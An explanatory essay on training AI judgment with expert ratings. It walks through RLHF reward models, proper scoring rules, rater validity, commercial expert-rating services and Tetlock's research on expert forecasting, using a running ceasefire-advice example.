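# Expert ratings as a training signal for wisdom and good judgment in AI

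## How does an expert's rating become a training signal?

An AI language model spends its longest stage of training learning to predict the next word across an enormous body of writing. Later stages shape how it answers questions, and several of these need a number that separates better answers from worse ones. For a sum or a piece of computer code, that number is easy to get by checking whether the answer works. But many of the questions on which people want advice have no answer key, because the evidence is incomplete and values conflict. Good judgment is the ability to choose and advise well under those conditions. One proposal for training AI in it is to have experts in a field rate the model's answers, and then train the model to produce answers they would rate highly.

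Suppose a government is fighting a border war and the enemy offers a ninety-day ceasefire. A minister asks an AI whether to accept. Draft A recommends accepting if outside observers watch two supply roads, and lists signs that would show the offer is a ruse. Draft B recommends refusing, because the enemy is short of shells and would use the pause to rearm. A panel of retired diplomats reads both drafts and prefers A. It takes several steps to turn that preference into a change in the model's advice.

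### From a verdict to a score

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides it into three steps: starting with a model that can already follow instructions, collecting people's preferences and training a second model to predict them, and then using the second model's scores to train the first.

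A language model picks each word partly at random, so developers can easily get two different drafts to compare by asking it the same question twice. They prefer to use drafts from the model they are training, or a closely related one, because models write differently and ratings of another model's writing are a worse guide to the answers that will come up in training.

The diplomats can then either score each draft separately, say from 1 to 5, or say which of the two they prefer. Lambert reports that projects usually use comparisons, with separate scores serving mostly as supplementary data. A severe diplomat and a generous one can agree that A is better than B even when their scores differ. But comparisons can lose information about how much better one draft is. Some early projects used an eight-point scale running from "A is far better" to "B is far better", then reduced each rating to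 a plain A or B before training. If one diplomat finds A slightly clearer and another thinks B would widen the war, the training data records both simply as preferring A.

No panel could read everything that the next stage requires. When Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, trained two models directly on an expert's scores, the runs went up to the order of 100,000 graded answers, and the "expert" was itself a stronger AI model. So developers usually fit a reward model, which predicts what the raters would prefer and can score any number of new drafts. It is typically a copy of a language model with a small added layer that turns a question and an answer into a single number, r. The usual link between these numbers and the raters' choices is a formula that goes back to the statisticians Bradley and Terry in 1952:

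P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

If the reward model gives draft A a score of 2.0 and draft B a score of 0.8, the gap is 1.2, and the predicted chance that a diplomat prefers A is 1/(1 + exp(−1.2)), or about 77%. Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Scores of 102.0 and 100.8 would also give 77% because the prediction depends only on the gap, so a score of 2.0 has no meaning as an absolute grade for the advice.

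Fitting works by penalising bad predictions. For each comparison, the penalty is −log P, where P is the probability the reward model gave to the rater's choice. The penalty is 0.26 if the diplomat picks A and 1.46 if the diplomat picks B, to which the reward model gave only 23%. Training adjusts the reward model's internal settings to lower the total penalty over thousands of such comparisons, on many questions.

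The formula allows for raters who are inconsistent or who disagree with each other, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out. If 77 diplomats in 100 prefer A to B, the best-fitting gap between the two scores is about 1.2. But the gap would be the same whether all hundred were mildly unsure or two camps held firm and opposite views about the war. Scores also can't reproduce cyclic preferences. Suppose a third draft, C, proposes a shorter truce, and the panel prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, perhaps because a different consideration stands out in each pairing. The scores would have to satisfy r_A > r_B > r_C > r_A, which is impossible. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) treats this limitation as a reason to look for richer models.

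### Training against the score

The next step is reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to produce outputs that score highly. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) uses a variant in which the model writes a group of answers to the same question and the algorithm compares each answer's score with the group's average. If four new drafts of the ceasefire advice score 2.0, 1.4, 0.8 and 0.2, the average is 1.1, and the drafts differ from it by +0.9, +0.3, −0.3 and −0.9. The algorithm then adjusts the model to make text like the first two drafts more likely and text like the last two less likely. It repeats this process with other questions.

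Nobody tells the model why a draft scored well. If drafts that mention outside observers tend to score highly, the model will mention observers more often, and it will also pick up whatever else high-scoring drafts share, including their tone and length. Many training methods add a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model, because the reward model is only an approximation and optimising too hard against it eventually stops improving the advice (over-optimisation). Ye and Benton, who count diplomacy among the "fuzzy" tasks that nobody can objectively verify, repeatedly train until the expert's own scores start to fall, then collect fresh feedback from the expert on the new answers and update the reward model before resuming.

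The reward model predicts the diplomats' ratings, which are themselves a proxy for good judgment. More ratings and better engineering can make those predictions more accurate, but they don't correct for any difference between what the diplomats rate highly and good judgment.

### Questions with an answer key

In mathematics and programming, developers can do without both stand-ins. In Lambert's example, a model has to add up the primes below 20. A short script extracts the final answer, compares it with 77 and returns a reward of 1 or 0. For code, the script runs the program on test cases. The reinforcement learning is much the same as before, but the reward now comes from a check that doesn't depend on how persuasive the answer sounds. This is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

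Forecasts are a middle case because they can't be checked when they are made but can be checked later. If a forecaster gives a 70% chance that a truce will hold for ninety days, the outcome will be known by the end of that period. The forecaster's credit then depends on the choice of scoring rule, a formula that turns a stated probability and an outcome into a score. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they really believe, and strictly proper if every other report has a worse expected score.

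The best-known example comes from Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*. Brier worked at the US Weather Bureau and worried about forecasters "playing the system", that is, issuing whatever forecast the scoring method favoured instead of the weather they expected. The Brier score in its common form is (r − y)², where r is the stated probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. Here is what it does to an adviser who privately believes that the truce has a 70% chance of holding:

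| Stated probability | Score if the truce holds | Score if it collapses | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| 100% | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.30 |

Reporting their true belief always gives an adviser the lowest, and therefore best, expected score. If the adviser believes the probability is p and reports r, the expected score is p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r², which rearranges to (r − p)² + p(1 − p). *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026) gives the same decomposition with the sign reversed. The adviser can't change p(1 − p), the uncertainty in the situation itself, and the other term is zero only when r equals p. Without the squaring, the rule would reward false certainty. If the score were the plain distance between r and the outcome y, an adviser who believes 70% would expect to lose 0.42 by saying 70% and only 0.30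 by saying 100%.

Rules like this work as training rewards. Turtel and colleagues trained an open model, GPT-OSS-120B, on 7,076 yes-or-no questions about news events whose outcomes were already on record, showing it only material from before a cutoff date. Training with the Brier score lowered the model's average score on 965 held-back test questions from 0.186 to 0.165. (Always stating the 28.5% rate at which the test events occurred would score about 0.204.) The model's calibration error, the gap between stated probabilities and how often events happened, fell from 0.110 to 0.057. A separate system recorded the outcomes without seeing the forecasts or the reasoning behind them, so the reward did not depend on anyone's approval.

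A developer can apply the same method to ordinary questions with right answers. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) gives a model 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, then subtracts the Brier score of its stated confidence. If the model reports its confidence honestly, its expected reward is p², where p is the chance that the answer is right. The model therefore does best by choosing the answer most likely to be correct and honestly stating how likely that is.

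### Why the ceasefire advice has no such score

A scoring rule compares a probability with an outcome, so it can't score advice like "accept, with observers on the supply roads," which is neither. Waiting to see what happens doesn't solve this. If the minister accepts the truce and it collapses in week five, nobody can observe the war that would have followed a refusal. The collapse also wouldn't show that the advice was bad, because a truce with a 70% chance of holding fails 30% of the time, and one war doesn't provide enough cases for luck to average out.

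Even if the adviser had every probability right, the minister would still have to weigh soldiers' lives this winter against a weaker position in the spring, and the interests of villagers on both sides of the line against those of voters in the capital. No later event would show how much weight each of these should have been given.

Developers can separate out the parts of the problem whose outcomes can later be checked. For example, "If we accept, will the truce last ninety days?" is a forecast, but it can be scored only if the minister accepts. Training on many such questions should improve the factual basis of the advice. The recommendation itself, which is the part people turn to experts for, remains unscored.

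RLHF already uses a proper scoring rule. The penalty used to fit the reward model, −log P, is the logarithmic score, one of the five strictly proper rules that Turtel and colleagues compare. Here it scores predictions of the event "the diplomat prefers draft A", so it favors accurate predictions of the panel's preferences but doesn't guarantee that the panel is right.

### What the experts should be rating

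The diplomats may reasonably want a definition of wisdom before they rate the drafts for it. A workable one is good judgment about important matters, including an understanding of the limits of one's own knowledge, but psychologists have proposed several accounts that differ in emphasis. *Imagining and building wise machines* (Johnson, Karimi and colleagues, 2024) sets out the main ones.

Psychologist Robert Sternberg's balance theory, proposed in 1998, treats wisdom as the use of knowledge and skill for the common good. In this theory, a wise person is guided by positive ethical values and balances their own interests against those of other people and society, and the short term against the long term. The Berlin model, developed by Paul Baltes and colleagues, treats wisdom as expertise in the important and difficult matters of life. Its five components are factual knowledge about human nature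 and life, practical knowledge of strategies for dealing with life's problems, attention to social context, recognition that people's values vary, and management of uncertainty.

These definitions of wisdom would not always produce the same rating. A diplomat applying the balance theory has to ask whether a draft serves anyone besides the minister's own side. A diplomat applying the Berlin model could rate a draft highly for its insight into the enemy's motives and its openness about what nobody knows, and give less weight to whose good it serves. A developer who asks for "wisdom" without defining it leaves each rater to choose a definition.

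Johnson and colleagues argue that the theories all treat wisdom as a way to handle what the paper calls intractable problems. In these problems, the values at stake may have no common scale, the possible outcomes may be impossible to list, or the situation may be far outside anyone's experience. The ceasefire offer plausibly has all three features. People handle such problems with rules of thumb and stories about cause and effect, which often conflict ("trust your own judgment", "trust the specialist"). On this account, wisdom lies largely in managing these rules and stories through metacognition, or thinking about one's own thinking. In one of the paper's examples, a world-class cardiologist consults a much more junior colleague who knows the patient's history better. This is wise because the cardiologist notices the limits of their own medical knowledge, even though that knowledge stays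 the same.

Draft A shows some of this when it lists the signs that would prove its recommendation wrong. Draft B might be right about the shells, but nothing in it would help the minister find out if it were wrong.

Psychologists already use human raters to measure wisdom and good judgment. In a typical test, a person reads about a social dilemma and reflects aloud on what to do, and raters score the reflection against criteria fixed in advance. Johnson and colleagues suggest testing AI in a similar way. They are warier about training, which normally rewards a model's outputs without examining the reasoning behind them, so an answer "may please a human judge for the wrong reasons". For example, a list of warning signs can come from real attention to what might go wrong or from a habit of ending advice with such a list, and experts who see only the answer can't tell which.

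### Agreement is not accuracy

Suppose instead that all five diplomats on the panel gave B a 6 and A a 3 on a scale from 1 to 7. A month later they rated the drafts again and gave the same marks. By the usual standard these ratings are excellent, because they are perfectly reliable. Reliability is the extent to which ratings of the same answer agree across raters or occasions.

All five, however, had read the same mistaken intelligence briefing, which put the enemy two weeks from running out of shells. The enemy in fact had enough for a year and had offered the truce for domestic reasons, so draft B's argument rested on a falsehood that none of the five caught. Their ratings lacked validity, meaning that they did not measure the quality they were supposed to measure. The reward model is fitted to the ratings whether or not they are valid. Unanimous ratings are the easiest to predict, and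 training would push the AI firmly towards drafts like B.

Adding raters reduces only the errors that the raters do not share. If every rater's mark is off by a common amount b, plus a random error of their own with standard deviation s, the expected squared error of the average of n raters is b² + s²/n. If b is 3 points and s is 1, a single diplomat's mark has an expected squared error of 10, and averaging the marks of twenty-five diplomats lowers it to 9.04. Random disagreement also does damage, because it does not track quality, and a larger panel is a good remedy for it. A developer can estimate s from the ratings alone, but estimating b requires a source other than the panel for what the draft deserved, and there may be no such source for the ceasefire advice as a whole.

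## Why train an AI's judgment on expert ratings at all?

Lukas Finnveden made the case for expert feedback in Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), out of concern that AI could get much better at building technology while staying mediocre at understanding the world. Developers can quickly test whether code and robots work. Policy analysis, geopolitical strategy and philosophy can rarely be checked so quickly, and they also draw on messier evidence and attract more political bias. Finnveden points out that it is easier to tell that a new technology is powerful than to tell whether someone has correctly forecast that releasing it would cause a catastrophe.

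One of the essay's suggestions is to train models on feedback from superforecasters (people with exceptional records at predicting world events), policy analysts and researchers in AI strategy. Finnveden argues that the need for human feedback depends on how far ahead a forecast looks. AI systems can write, answer and mark questions about tomorrow's newspaper in bulk. For events one to twelve months away, there are fewer results to learn from, but enough to find out which kinds of reasoning tend to work. For anything more than a year away, Finnveden expects no ground truth to train on, so developers will "have to rely on human feedback".

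Many questions that people asked in 2015 about 2020 now have answers, so that last step is too strong if taken literally. But a current model's training data covers 2020, so the model would be recalling the answers rather than forecasting. A model trained only on older text would avoid this, but Finnveden reports that working out the true date of documents is surprisingly difficult. If developers solve the dating problem, they will be able to check some long-range forecasts against known outcomes and will need experts less, though value judgments like the minister's will still have no outcome to check against.

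Finnveden is also a cautious advocate, giving the idea a single line among many and warning that such work helps people find the truth only if developers take care not to train for persuasiveness instead. The essay also advises against projects that rely on human knowledge where more computing power might work, because methods that use more computing power have tended to win in the end. Expert ratings are human knowledge, so this advice counts against using them for short-range forecasting, but much less for questions where no amount of computing would produce an answer key.

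Developers need a substitute for the missing answer key, but that need alone doesn't justify using expert ratings. Whether the ratings are a good substitute depends on what experts can recognize in an answer.

### Recognising good advice without being able to write it

A retired diplomat who would never have thought of posting observers on two supply roads could still see, on reading draft A, that it is a good idea. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) explains that judging should generally be easier than writing because a judge only has to look at one answer instead of searching a vast space of possible ones. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022) gives the example that criticising a poor story plot is easier than writing a good story.

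If this is right, experts can train a model to give better advice than they could write themselves. Suppose that the quality of the model's drafts and the diplomats' ratings both follow bell curves, with a correlation of 0.5 between them. The model writes sixteen drafts and the diplomats keep the one they rate highest. On average, the top rating is about 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the expected quality of the chosen draft is half that, about 0.88 above the mean. A draft of that quality is better than roughly 81% of the model's drafts, and reinforcement learning can then make drafts like it more common. The gain is proportional to the correlation, so weaker correlations give smaller gains. *Rubric Curriculum RL* says that selecting with an approximate judgment raises expected quality without guaranteeing a correct answer, so even at 0.5 a particular choice may be bad.

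It's less clear that the claim holds for advice. *The Future of Facts* (2026) distinguishes several things researchers have called a gap between generating and verifying. Picking a name from a list is easier than remembering it, and for many computational problems, checking a solution is easier than finding one. Researchers can measure the gap in both cases because they know the right answers, but aesthetic work is hard to measure objectively. Advice on a truce has the same problem, so the claim that diplomats can recognise good advice more easily than they can write it rests largely on analogy.

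Writing an answer can also be easier than checking it, as *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) points out, because writing gets easier as the number of acceptable answers grows. Anyone can draw two networks of dots and lines that differ in structure by giving one of them an extra line, but deciding whether two large networks drawn by someone else differ can take far more work. The ceasefire question also has many acceptable answers, and a disastrous answer may differ from a sound one by a single false premise. A writer can claim in one sentence that the enemy is short of shells, but checking that claim takes an intelligence service. Diplomats can be expected to catch faults that are visible on the page, such as a missing option or a recommendation that doesn't follow from the reasons given, but they have no such advantage on facts they can't look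 up.

### Rating arguments instead of conclusions

Diplomats may agree that the case for a truce is well made but still disagree about whether to accept the truce. The central thesis of *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) is that people can rate the arguments on what the paper calls conceptual questions with less controversy than the conclusions. These questions, such as whether humans have free will, have no accessible ground truth and no accepted method of finding it, but people can make progress on them by debating.

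Their example is about utilitarianism, the moral theory that the right action is the one with the best consequences for everyone's overall good. Alice proposes the theory. Bob could object that our moral intuitions seem to depend on more than consequences in cases like the trolley problem, where saving several people means killing one. Or he could object that the theory struggles when the amounts of good are infinite. Both objections are sensible if Alice hasn't addressed them. But the infinity objection becomes nearly irrelevant if she has limited the theory to finite cases, and a bare appeal to the trolley problem becomes weak if she has already dealt with the theory's counterintuitive results. The trolley objection is more central, but the infinity objection is easier to make airtight because the trolley objection will always appeal to intuition. A utilitarian and an opponent of utilitarianism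 could agree on all of this.

The example also shows why Cooper and colleagues want raters to see an argument in context, and sometimes to score qualities such as centrality separately. Diplomats could rate the ceasefire drafts the same way. A diplomat who would refuse any truce could still mark draft B down for offering no evidence of the shell shortage.

Cooper and colleagues concede that the thesis is hard to justify in theory, and point to the practice of philosophy instead. Few big philosophical debates have ended, but both sides often agree on which arguments are important, and textbooks mostly teach those arguments. This is decent evidence that people can assess arguments without agreeing on conclusions. It fits less well with the paper's second thesis, that assessing arguments helps people make progress on the conclusions, because philosophers have long agreed on which arguments matter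 without settling much. A defender could reply that eliminating bad arguments is progress even when several good positions remain.

Raters' views on disputed conclusions also affect their ratings. When Cooper and colleagues tried the method, raters with opposite views on a critique's conclusion came to agree closely on its strength, but arguments built on intuition were harder to rate, because people's intuitions tend to match their conclusions. Raters also had to decide how much background knowledge to use. One text argued that parents who use IVF to choose an embryo that will be deaf do something morally close to making a newborn deaf. A critique replied that an act is wrong only if it is worse for some particular person, and the selected child would otherwise not have existed. That critique is fairly strong at face value, but weaker for a rater who considers the known arguments against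 that view of wrongness.

A model trained on such ratings might learn to argue well about the truce. But the minister still needs a yes or a no, which means weighing a central but shaky argument against a minor but solid one. The diplomats would disagree again about how to weigh them.

### What experts notice

Crowd workers are much cheaper than diplomats, so the case for experts depends partly on whether they catch things that crowd workers miss. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) compared crowd workers' and experts' ratings of how empathic messages were. Agreement between the two groups ranged from 0.1 to 0.63, with a median of 0.33, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The crowd workers were also more generous, perhaps because they responded to the kind intentions they perceived rather than to what the messages expressed.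 The paper suggests that people who can't write a highly empathic message may also fail to recognise one. If so, a developer has to find people who are good at judging empathy.

That comparison takes the experts as the standard, so it shows that crowd workers differ from experts but not that the experts are right. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) measured accuracy on a task about whether the word "they" is singular or plural. Local students with expertise in the English language got 80.8% right, compared with 69.0% for crowd workers without it, though inattention may explain some of the crowd workers' errors. Crowd workers who called themselves English-language experts got 68.5%. The paper suggests that the recruitment platform's description of this expertise may not have made clear that it meant linguistics. A developer who pays extra for experts therefore needs to verify their expertise.

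Another reason is practical, and it gets stronger as AI improves. According to *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025), reward models already outperform non-expert raters in many cases, and only the highest-quality annotations can improve them further. Non-expert ratings therefore add little, but people with the expertise to judge long pieces of writing are notoriously hard to hire.

All of this assumes that developers collect ratings to find something out. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) calls this the evidence model, and under it expertise is a natural qualification for raters. If a developer wanted to learn what the public would accept, diplomats would have no special standing. The ceasefire advice involves both kinds of question. Diplomats probably know better than most people whether observers could detect rearmament, but it is much less obvious that they know better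 how many lives a stronger position in the spring is worth.

### Expert judgment as a product

The start-up Forum AI sells a version of this proposal. Axios' *Campbell Brown co-launches Forum AI* (2025) reports that Brown, a former news anchor and head of news at Meta, co-founded it with $3 million in seed funding and a network of more than 500 experts. They include former US Treasury Secretary Larry Summers, former House Speaker Kevin McCarthy and the historian Niall Ferguson. For a monthly fee, the company evaluates how AI systems handle subjects such as geopolitics and mental health. It also supplies training data.

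Forum AI's *When AI Needs Judgment, Not Just Data* argues that contract workers are adequate for technical labelling but not for matters of judgment. A junior psychologist doing side work, for example, will assess mental health advice differently from a researcher who has studied adolescents for decades. Leading experts have little time, so the company builds AI judges to imitate them. Forum AI's *We're Teaching AI to Think Like World-Class Experts* describes the process for political questions. Staff interview experts at length about how they would analyse an answer, and turn the interviews into criteria. The experts apply the criteria to real chatbot answers, and staff revise the criteria wherever experts acting in good faith disagree. The AI judges then learn from both the experts' ratings and the reasoning behind them, which gives them more information than a reward model fitted only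 to preferences. However, the company says that the judges capture the "central tendency" of expert opinion and that it refers the hardest cases to people.

The main published figure comes from Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench*, which announced a test of four chatbots on news questions. The company adjusted its AI judges until they agreed with the experts' consensus 86% of the time, then had them grade 12,542 answers. Almost a quarter failed for lack of neutrality. If the experts failed a similar share, a judge that passed every answer would agree with them on neutrality about 75% of the time, so 86% is less impressive than it sounds. The figure would also be inflated if the company measured it on the same answers it used to adjust the judges. The announcement, which leaves the full methodology to a white paper, doesn't report how often the experts agreed with each other, which would be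 the most useful comparison.

About 30% of the answers contained at least one factual error, such as a wrong date or a misattributed quotation. These errors matter, but a careful fact-checker could find most of them without a former cabinet minister's expertise. The benchmark also grades existing chatbots, so it can't show that training on the judges' scores would improve a model's judgment.

Brown told Bloomberg that AI companies are "essentially grading their own homework" (*Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms*, carried by The Star, 2026). Anthropic, whose chatbot was among the four, responded by asking to review the underlying data. Forum AI has a commercial interest in showing that expert evaluation is needed, because it sells expert evaluation and training data to AI companies. Axios reports that the venture fund of one such company, Perplexity, invested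 in Forum AI. Some of the experts hold equity, and others joined because they saw a branding opportunity in having chatbots cite them. These interests don't make the results wrong.

### The case for checkable reasoning instead

*Tentatively against making AIs ‘wise’*, a prize-winning entry in a 2024 essay competition on automating wisdom and philosophy, argues that wisdom is the wrong thing to build into AI for now. It defines wisdom as "the ability to intuitively form good views about important topics". On this definition, a wise person is like a firefighter who senses that a building is dangerous without knowing how. Such people can easily report an intuition but not its real grounds, and any reasons they offer afterwards may be rationalisations.

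The essay concerns AI systems whose intuitions are better than ours but not reliable enough to trust blindly. It favors what it calls a "Peter Singer AI", which works out the implications of shared moral intuitions in steps that people can check, over a "Dalai Lama AI", whose insights may be excellent but whose reasoning is hard to follow. People would keep supplying the moral intuitions until they had good reason to trust the AI's.

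Training on expert ratings seems likely to produce the AI that the essay warns against. A diplomat who prefers one draft over another may not be able to fully explain why, and training on that preference doesn't require anyone to write down a reason.

A defender of expert ratings can answer that someone still has to check the reasoning, even when it is checkable. A script can check a sum, but not whether the history of similar truces supports the claim that this one will hold. The person who checks that step is in effect an expert giving a rating. Cooper and colleagues have their raters score each argument for clarity, partly because flaws can be hard to spot in a tangled argument. Expert ratings can therefore reward the transparency that the essay argues for.

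The essay's own analogy also supports the defender's case. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, combined a network that proposed promising moves with a search through possible continuations. *Tentatively against making AIs ‘wise’* likens the network to wisdom and the search to careful reasoning, and notes that the search would have been unmanageable without the network because there are so many possible games. An AI reasoning step by step about a ceasefire also needs something to direct its attention to the supply roads rather than to irrelevant facts. The objector can accept this and still insist that the final recommendation rest on reasons that people can inspect.

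But experts may know more than they can put into reasons that others can check. For *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) prompted an AI model to produce work at three levels of quality on each of 30 legal tasks, then had practising lawyers assess it. When the lawyers scored the work against detailed written criteria, their ranking had an average correlation of only 0.150 with the intended one. When they chose the better of two pieces, the correlation was 0.908, and they took less than half the time. Individual choices were much less reliable than that correlation suggests, matching the intended order about 67% of the time, compared with 54% for the written criteria. AI graders also did better with comparisons, so some of the advantage may come from the format, or from weak criteria, rather than from lawyers' unspoken knowledge.

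Yang and colleagues note that comparisons are harder to audit, which is essentially the essay's complaint. A developer who collects only the diplomats' preferences can't show the minister why the model advises as it does, but a developer who accepts only itemised reasons may lose much of the judgment that made the diplomats worth asking. Collecting both takes more of the diplomats' time, but it would reveal the cases where they prefer one draft even though their stated criteria favour the other.

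## How good is expert judgment where it can be checked?

Psychologist Philip Tetlock spent almost twenty years asking experts to predict political and economic events and checking their predictions against what happened. His results, published in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), are the best-known evidence on how far to trust the kind of people who might sit on the ceasefire panel. However, they may not apply to a diplomat rating someone else's advice, because Tetlock studied forecasts.

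### Tetlock's study

The study collected about 29,000 predictions from 284 experts (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, *Forecasting Tournaments*, 2014). The experts were economists, political scientists, intelligence analysts and journalists whose work involved some forecasting (Tetlock and Gardner, lead essay in Cato Unbound's *About this Issue*, 2011). They typically had a doctorate and averaged twelve years' experience in their field (Collins, *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*).

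A typical question offered three possible outcomes, such as economic growth below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or above 3.25%. The expert divided ten points among the three to show how likely each one was. Tetlock then scored the answers for calibration (whether, for example, events given a 10% chance happened about 10% of the time) and for discrimination (whether the expert gave higher probabilities to things that happened than to things that didn't).

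The benchmark for pure chance was an imaginary chimpanzee that gives all three outcomes the same probability. The chimp is perfectly calibrated without knowing anything, because exactly one outcome in three always happens, but it has no discrimination at all. An expert who does know something can still lose to it through overconfidence. Suppose that the outcome an expert favours happens half the time, and each of the other two happens a quarter of the time. Adding up the Brier score over all three outcomes, with lower still being better, gives:

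| Forecast | Score if the favoured outcome happens | Score if another one happens | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chimp: 33%, 33%, 33% | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Expert: 80%, 10%, 10% | 0.06 | 1.46 | 0.76 |
| Expert: 50%, 25%, 25% | 0.38 | 0.88 | 0.63 |

The two experts know equally much about which outcome is likely, but the one who says 80% does worse than the chimp.

Tetlock and Gardner report that experts, on average, did slightly better than random guessing and slightly worse than a rule that always predicted more of the same. Formal statistical models beat everyone. According to LeCompte's chapter-by-chapter review of *Expert Political Judgment*, specialists did about as well as "dilettantes", professionals forecasting outside their own specialty. Both groups expected too much change, specialists more so. Berkeley undergraduates did far worse than either group, so knowledge does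 help up to a point, which Tetlock and Gardner put at roughly the level of an attentive reader of *The Economist*. A diplomat's thirty years in a region may therefore add very little to a forecast of whether a truce there will hold.

### Foxes, hedgehogs and famous experts

Tetlock considered the main finding to be a difference between two kinds of expert, which the averages hide. He borrowed their names from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin: hedgehogs know one big thing and apply it everywhere, while foxes know many small things and piece them together. Hedgehogs tended to say "moreover" and to call events certain or impossible, while foxes often said "however". According to the essay in Cato Unbound, the hedgehogs lost soundly to the chimp, while the foxes beat it and sometimes beat the extrapolation rule, though not by much. Political ideology, qualifications and access to classified information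 did not distinguish the two groups.

Foxes were also better at changing their minds. Tetlock asked experts how likely various events would be if their own view of a situation were right and if a rival view were right. Once the outcomes were known, he used Bayes' theorem (the rule for revising a probability given new evidence) to calculate how much each expert should have revised their confidence in their own view. LeCompte reports that after a wrong forecast, foxes made 59% of the prescribed change and hedgehogs 19%, while after a correct one, foxes made 60% and hedgehogs 80%.

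Foxes underreacted to good and bad news about equally, while hedgehogs accepted the good news and mostly ignored the bad. If a diplomat is 70% sure that the enemy is bluffing, and events should have lowered that to 40%, a typical fox ends up at about 52% and a typical hedgehog at about 64%. Some hedgehogs became more confident after being wrong. Experts of both kinds also made excuses for their errors, such as that the event had nearly happened or would still happen later, but rarely made the same excuses for their rivals.

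A review reposted on the blog Isegoria quotes Tetlock as finding that experts "in demand" were more overconfident than their obscure colleagues. Television need not be the cause, since producers prefer guests who sound sure. Either way, a developer who recruits raters for their public standing may be selecting for overconfidence.

Averaging a panel's forecasts can correct some of these errors. Collins reports that the hedgehogs' average forecast was more accurate than 95% of individual hedgehogs. It was about as accurate as the foxes' average forecast, which beat only about 70% of individual foxes. The hedgehogs had erred in many different directions, so their errors partly cancelled out. A panel of hedgehogs from a single school of thought would not get this benefit.

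### Were the questions unfair?

Economist Bryan Caplan admired Tetlock's book but thought it made experts look worse than they are. In *Tackling Tetlock* (Bet On It), Caplan notes that one of Tetlock's rules for choosing questions was to avoid bothering experts too often with "dumb" ones. A question seems dumb to an expert when everyone in the field knows the answer. Leaving out such questions removes the ones experts agree on and probably get right, so on Caplan's reading the study found overconfidence only about controversial questions.

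The three-way format also made the chimp's random guesses look better than they otherwise would. Someone who knew nothing about economic growth might have guessed 40%, but Tetlock had already divided the possibilities into sensible ranges. In *My Defense of Experts Against the Leading Expert*, on Bet On It, Caplan concludes that the questions were too hard for experts and too easy for chimps. He also complains that Tetlock paid too little attention to the undergraduates, who were an elite group by most standards and did much worse than the chimp. The book's results therefore favour experts over ordinary people, the opposite of what some readers took from it.

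This is a good defence of experts in general, but it helps less with the ceasefire, because whether to accept the truce is the kind of contested question that Tetlock's rule allowed. Caplan's point suggests that the panel would be valuable for catching claims no specialist would believe, such as a draft that misunderstands what a ceasefire line is. That matters less as AI models get better at avoiding such errors. The extrapolation rule's performance is also harder to explain away than the chimp's, since the rule used no knowledge of politics and was applied to the same questions as the experts.

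Tetlock later defended the experts. The 2005 study had no public winners or losers, and Tetlock had to promise anonymity to get wary professionals to take part. It therefore measured how experts typically forecast. Tetlock and colleagues contrast it with a later project designed to find out how well people can forecast when they try.

### Some people are consistently good at it

That project was a tournament that IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, began in 2011. Five research teams competed to give the most accurate probabilities on hundreds of questions, most of them about events between a month and a year away. One question, cited in AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, was whether a violent incident in the South China Sea would kill anyone in 2013. The organisers picked questions where a reasonable answer lay between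 10% and 90%, so the test was no easier in Caplan's sense.

Tetlock and Barbara Mellers's team, the Good Judgment Project, won. Its best method was on the right side of 50% for 86.2% of daily forecasts and beat the simple average of a control group by 60%. Tetlock and colleagues attribute roughly 10% of its lead over the other research teams to recruiting and keeping better forecasters. Training forecasters to avoid common biases made them about 10% better than untrained forecasters, and working in teams or prediction markets made them about 10% better than working alone. Better ways of combining forecasts, including pushing the average closer to 0% or 100%, improved on simple averaging by 35%.

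Each year the project put the top 2% of its forecasters in elite teams as "superforecasters". They didn't drift back towards the average the following year, as they would have if their success had been luck. But the project had also given them a flattering title and talented teammates, and teamwork by itself improves accuracy, so the result doesn't isolate individual skill. Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge that they had not yet tested the label's effect. LeCompte notes that in the 2005 study, experts who did well on short-term forecasts also did well on long-term ones and on subjects outside their field, which is independent evidence of skill.

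Forecasting skill exists, but a CV is a poor guide to who has it. *Insights into the Accuracy of Social Scientists' Forecasts of Societal Change* (2023) complicates this a little. Igor Grossmann and colleagues asked teams of social scientists (86 in the first round, 120 in the second) to forecast a year of monthly changes in measures such as life satisfaction, political polarisation and racial bias in the United States. On average, the teams did no better than simple statistical models or the combined guesses of 802 members of the public. But the more accurate teams tended to have expertise in the specific topic, draw on several disciplines and use simple models built on past data.

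In a 2022 tournament, experts and superforecasters made forecasts about threats to humanity. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored 169 participants on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, and found the two groups about equally accurate overall. Both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more than experts. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had put the chance of this happening by 2025 at 2.3%, and experts had put it at 8.6% (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025).

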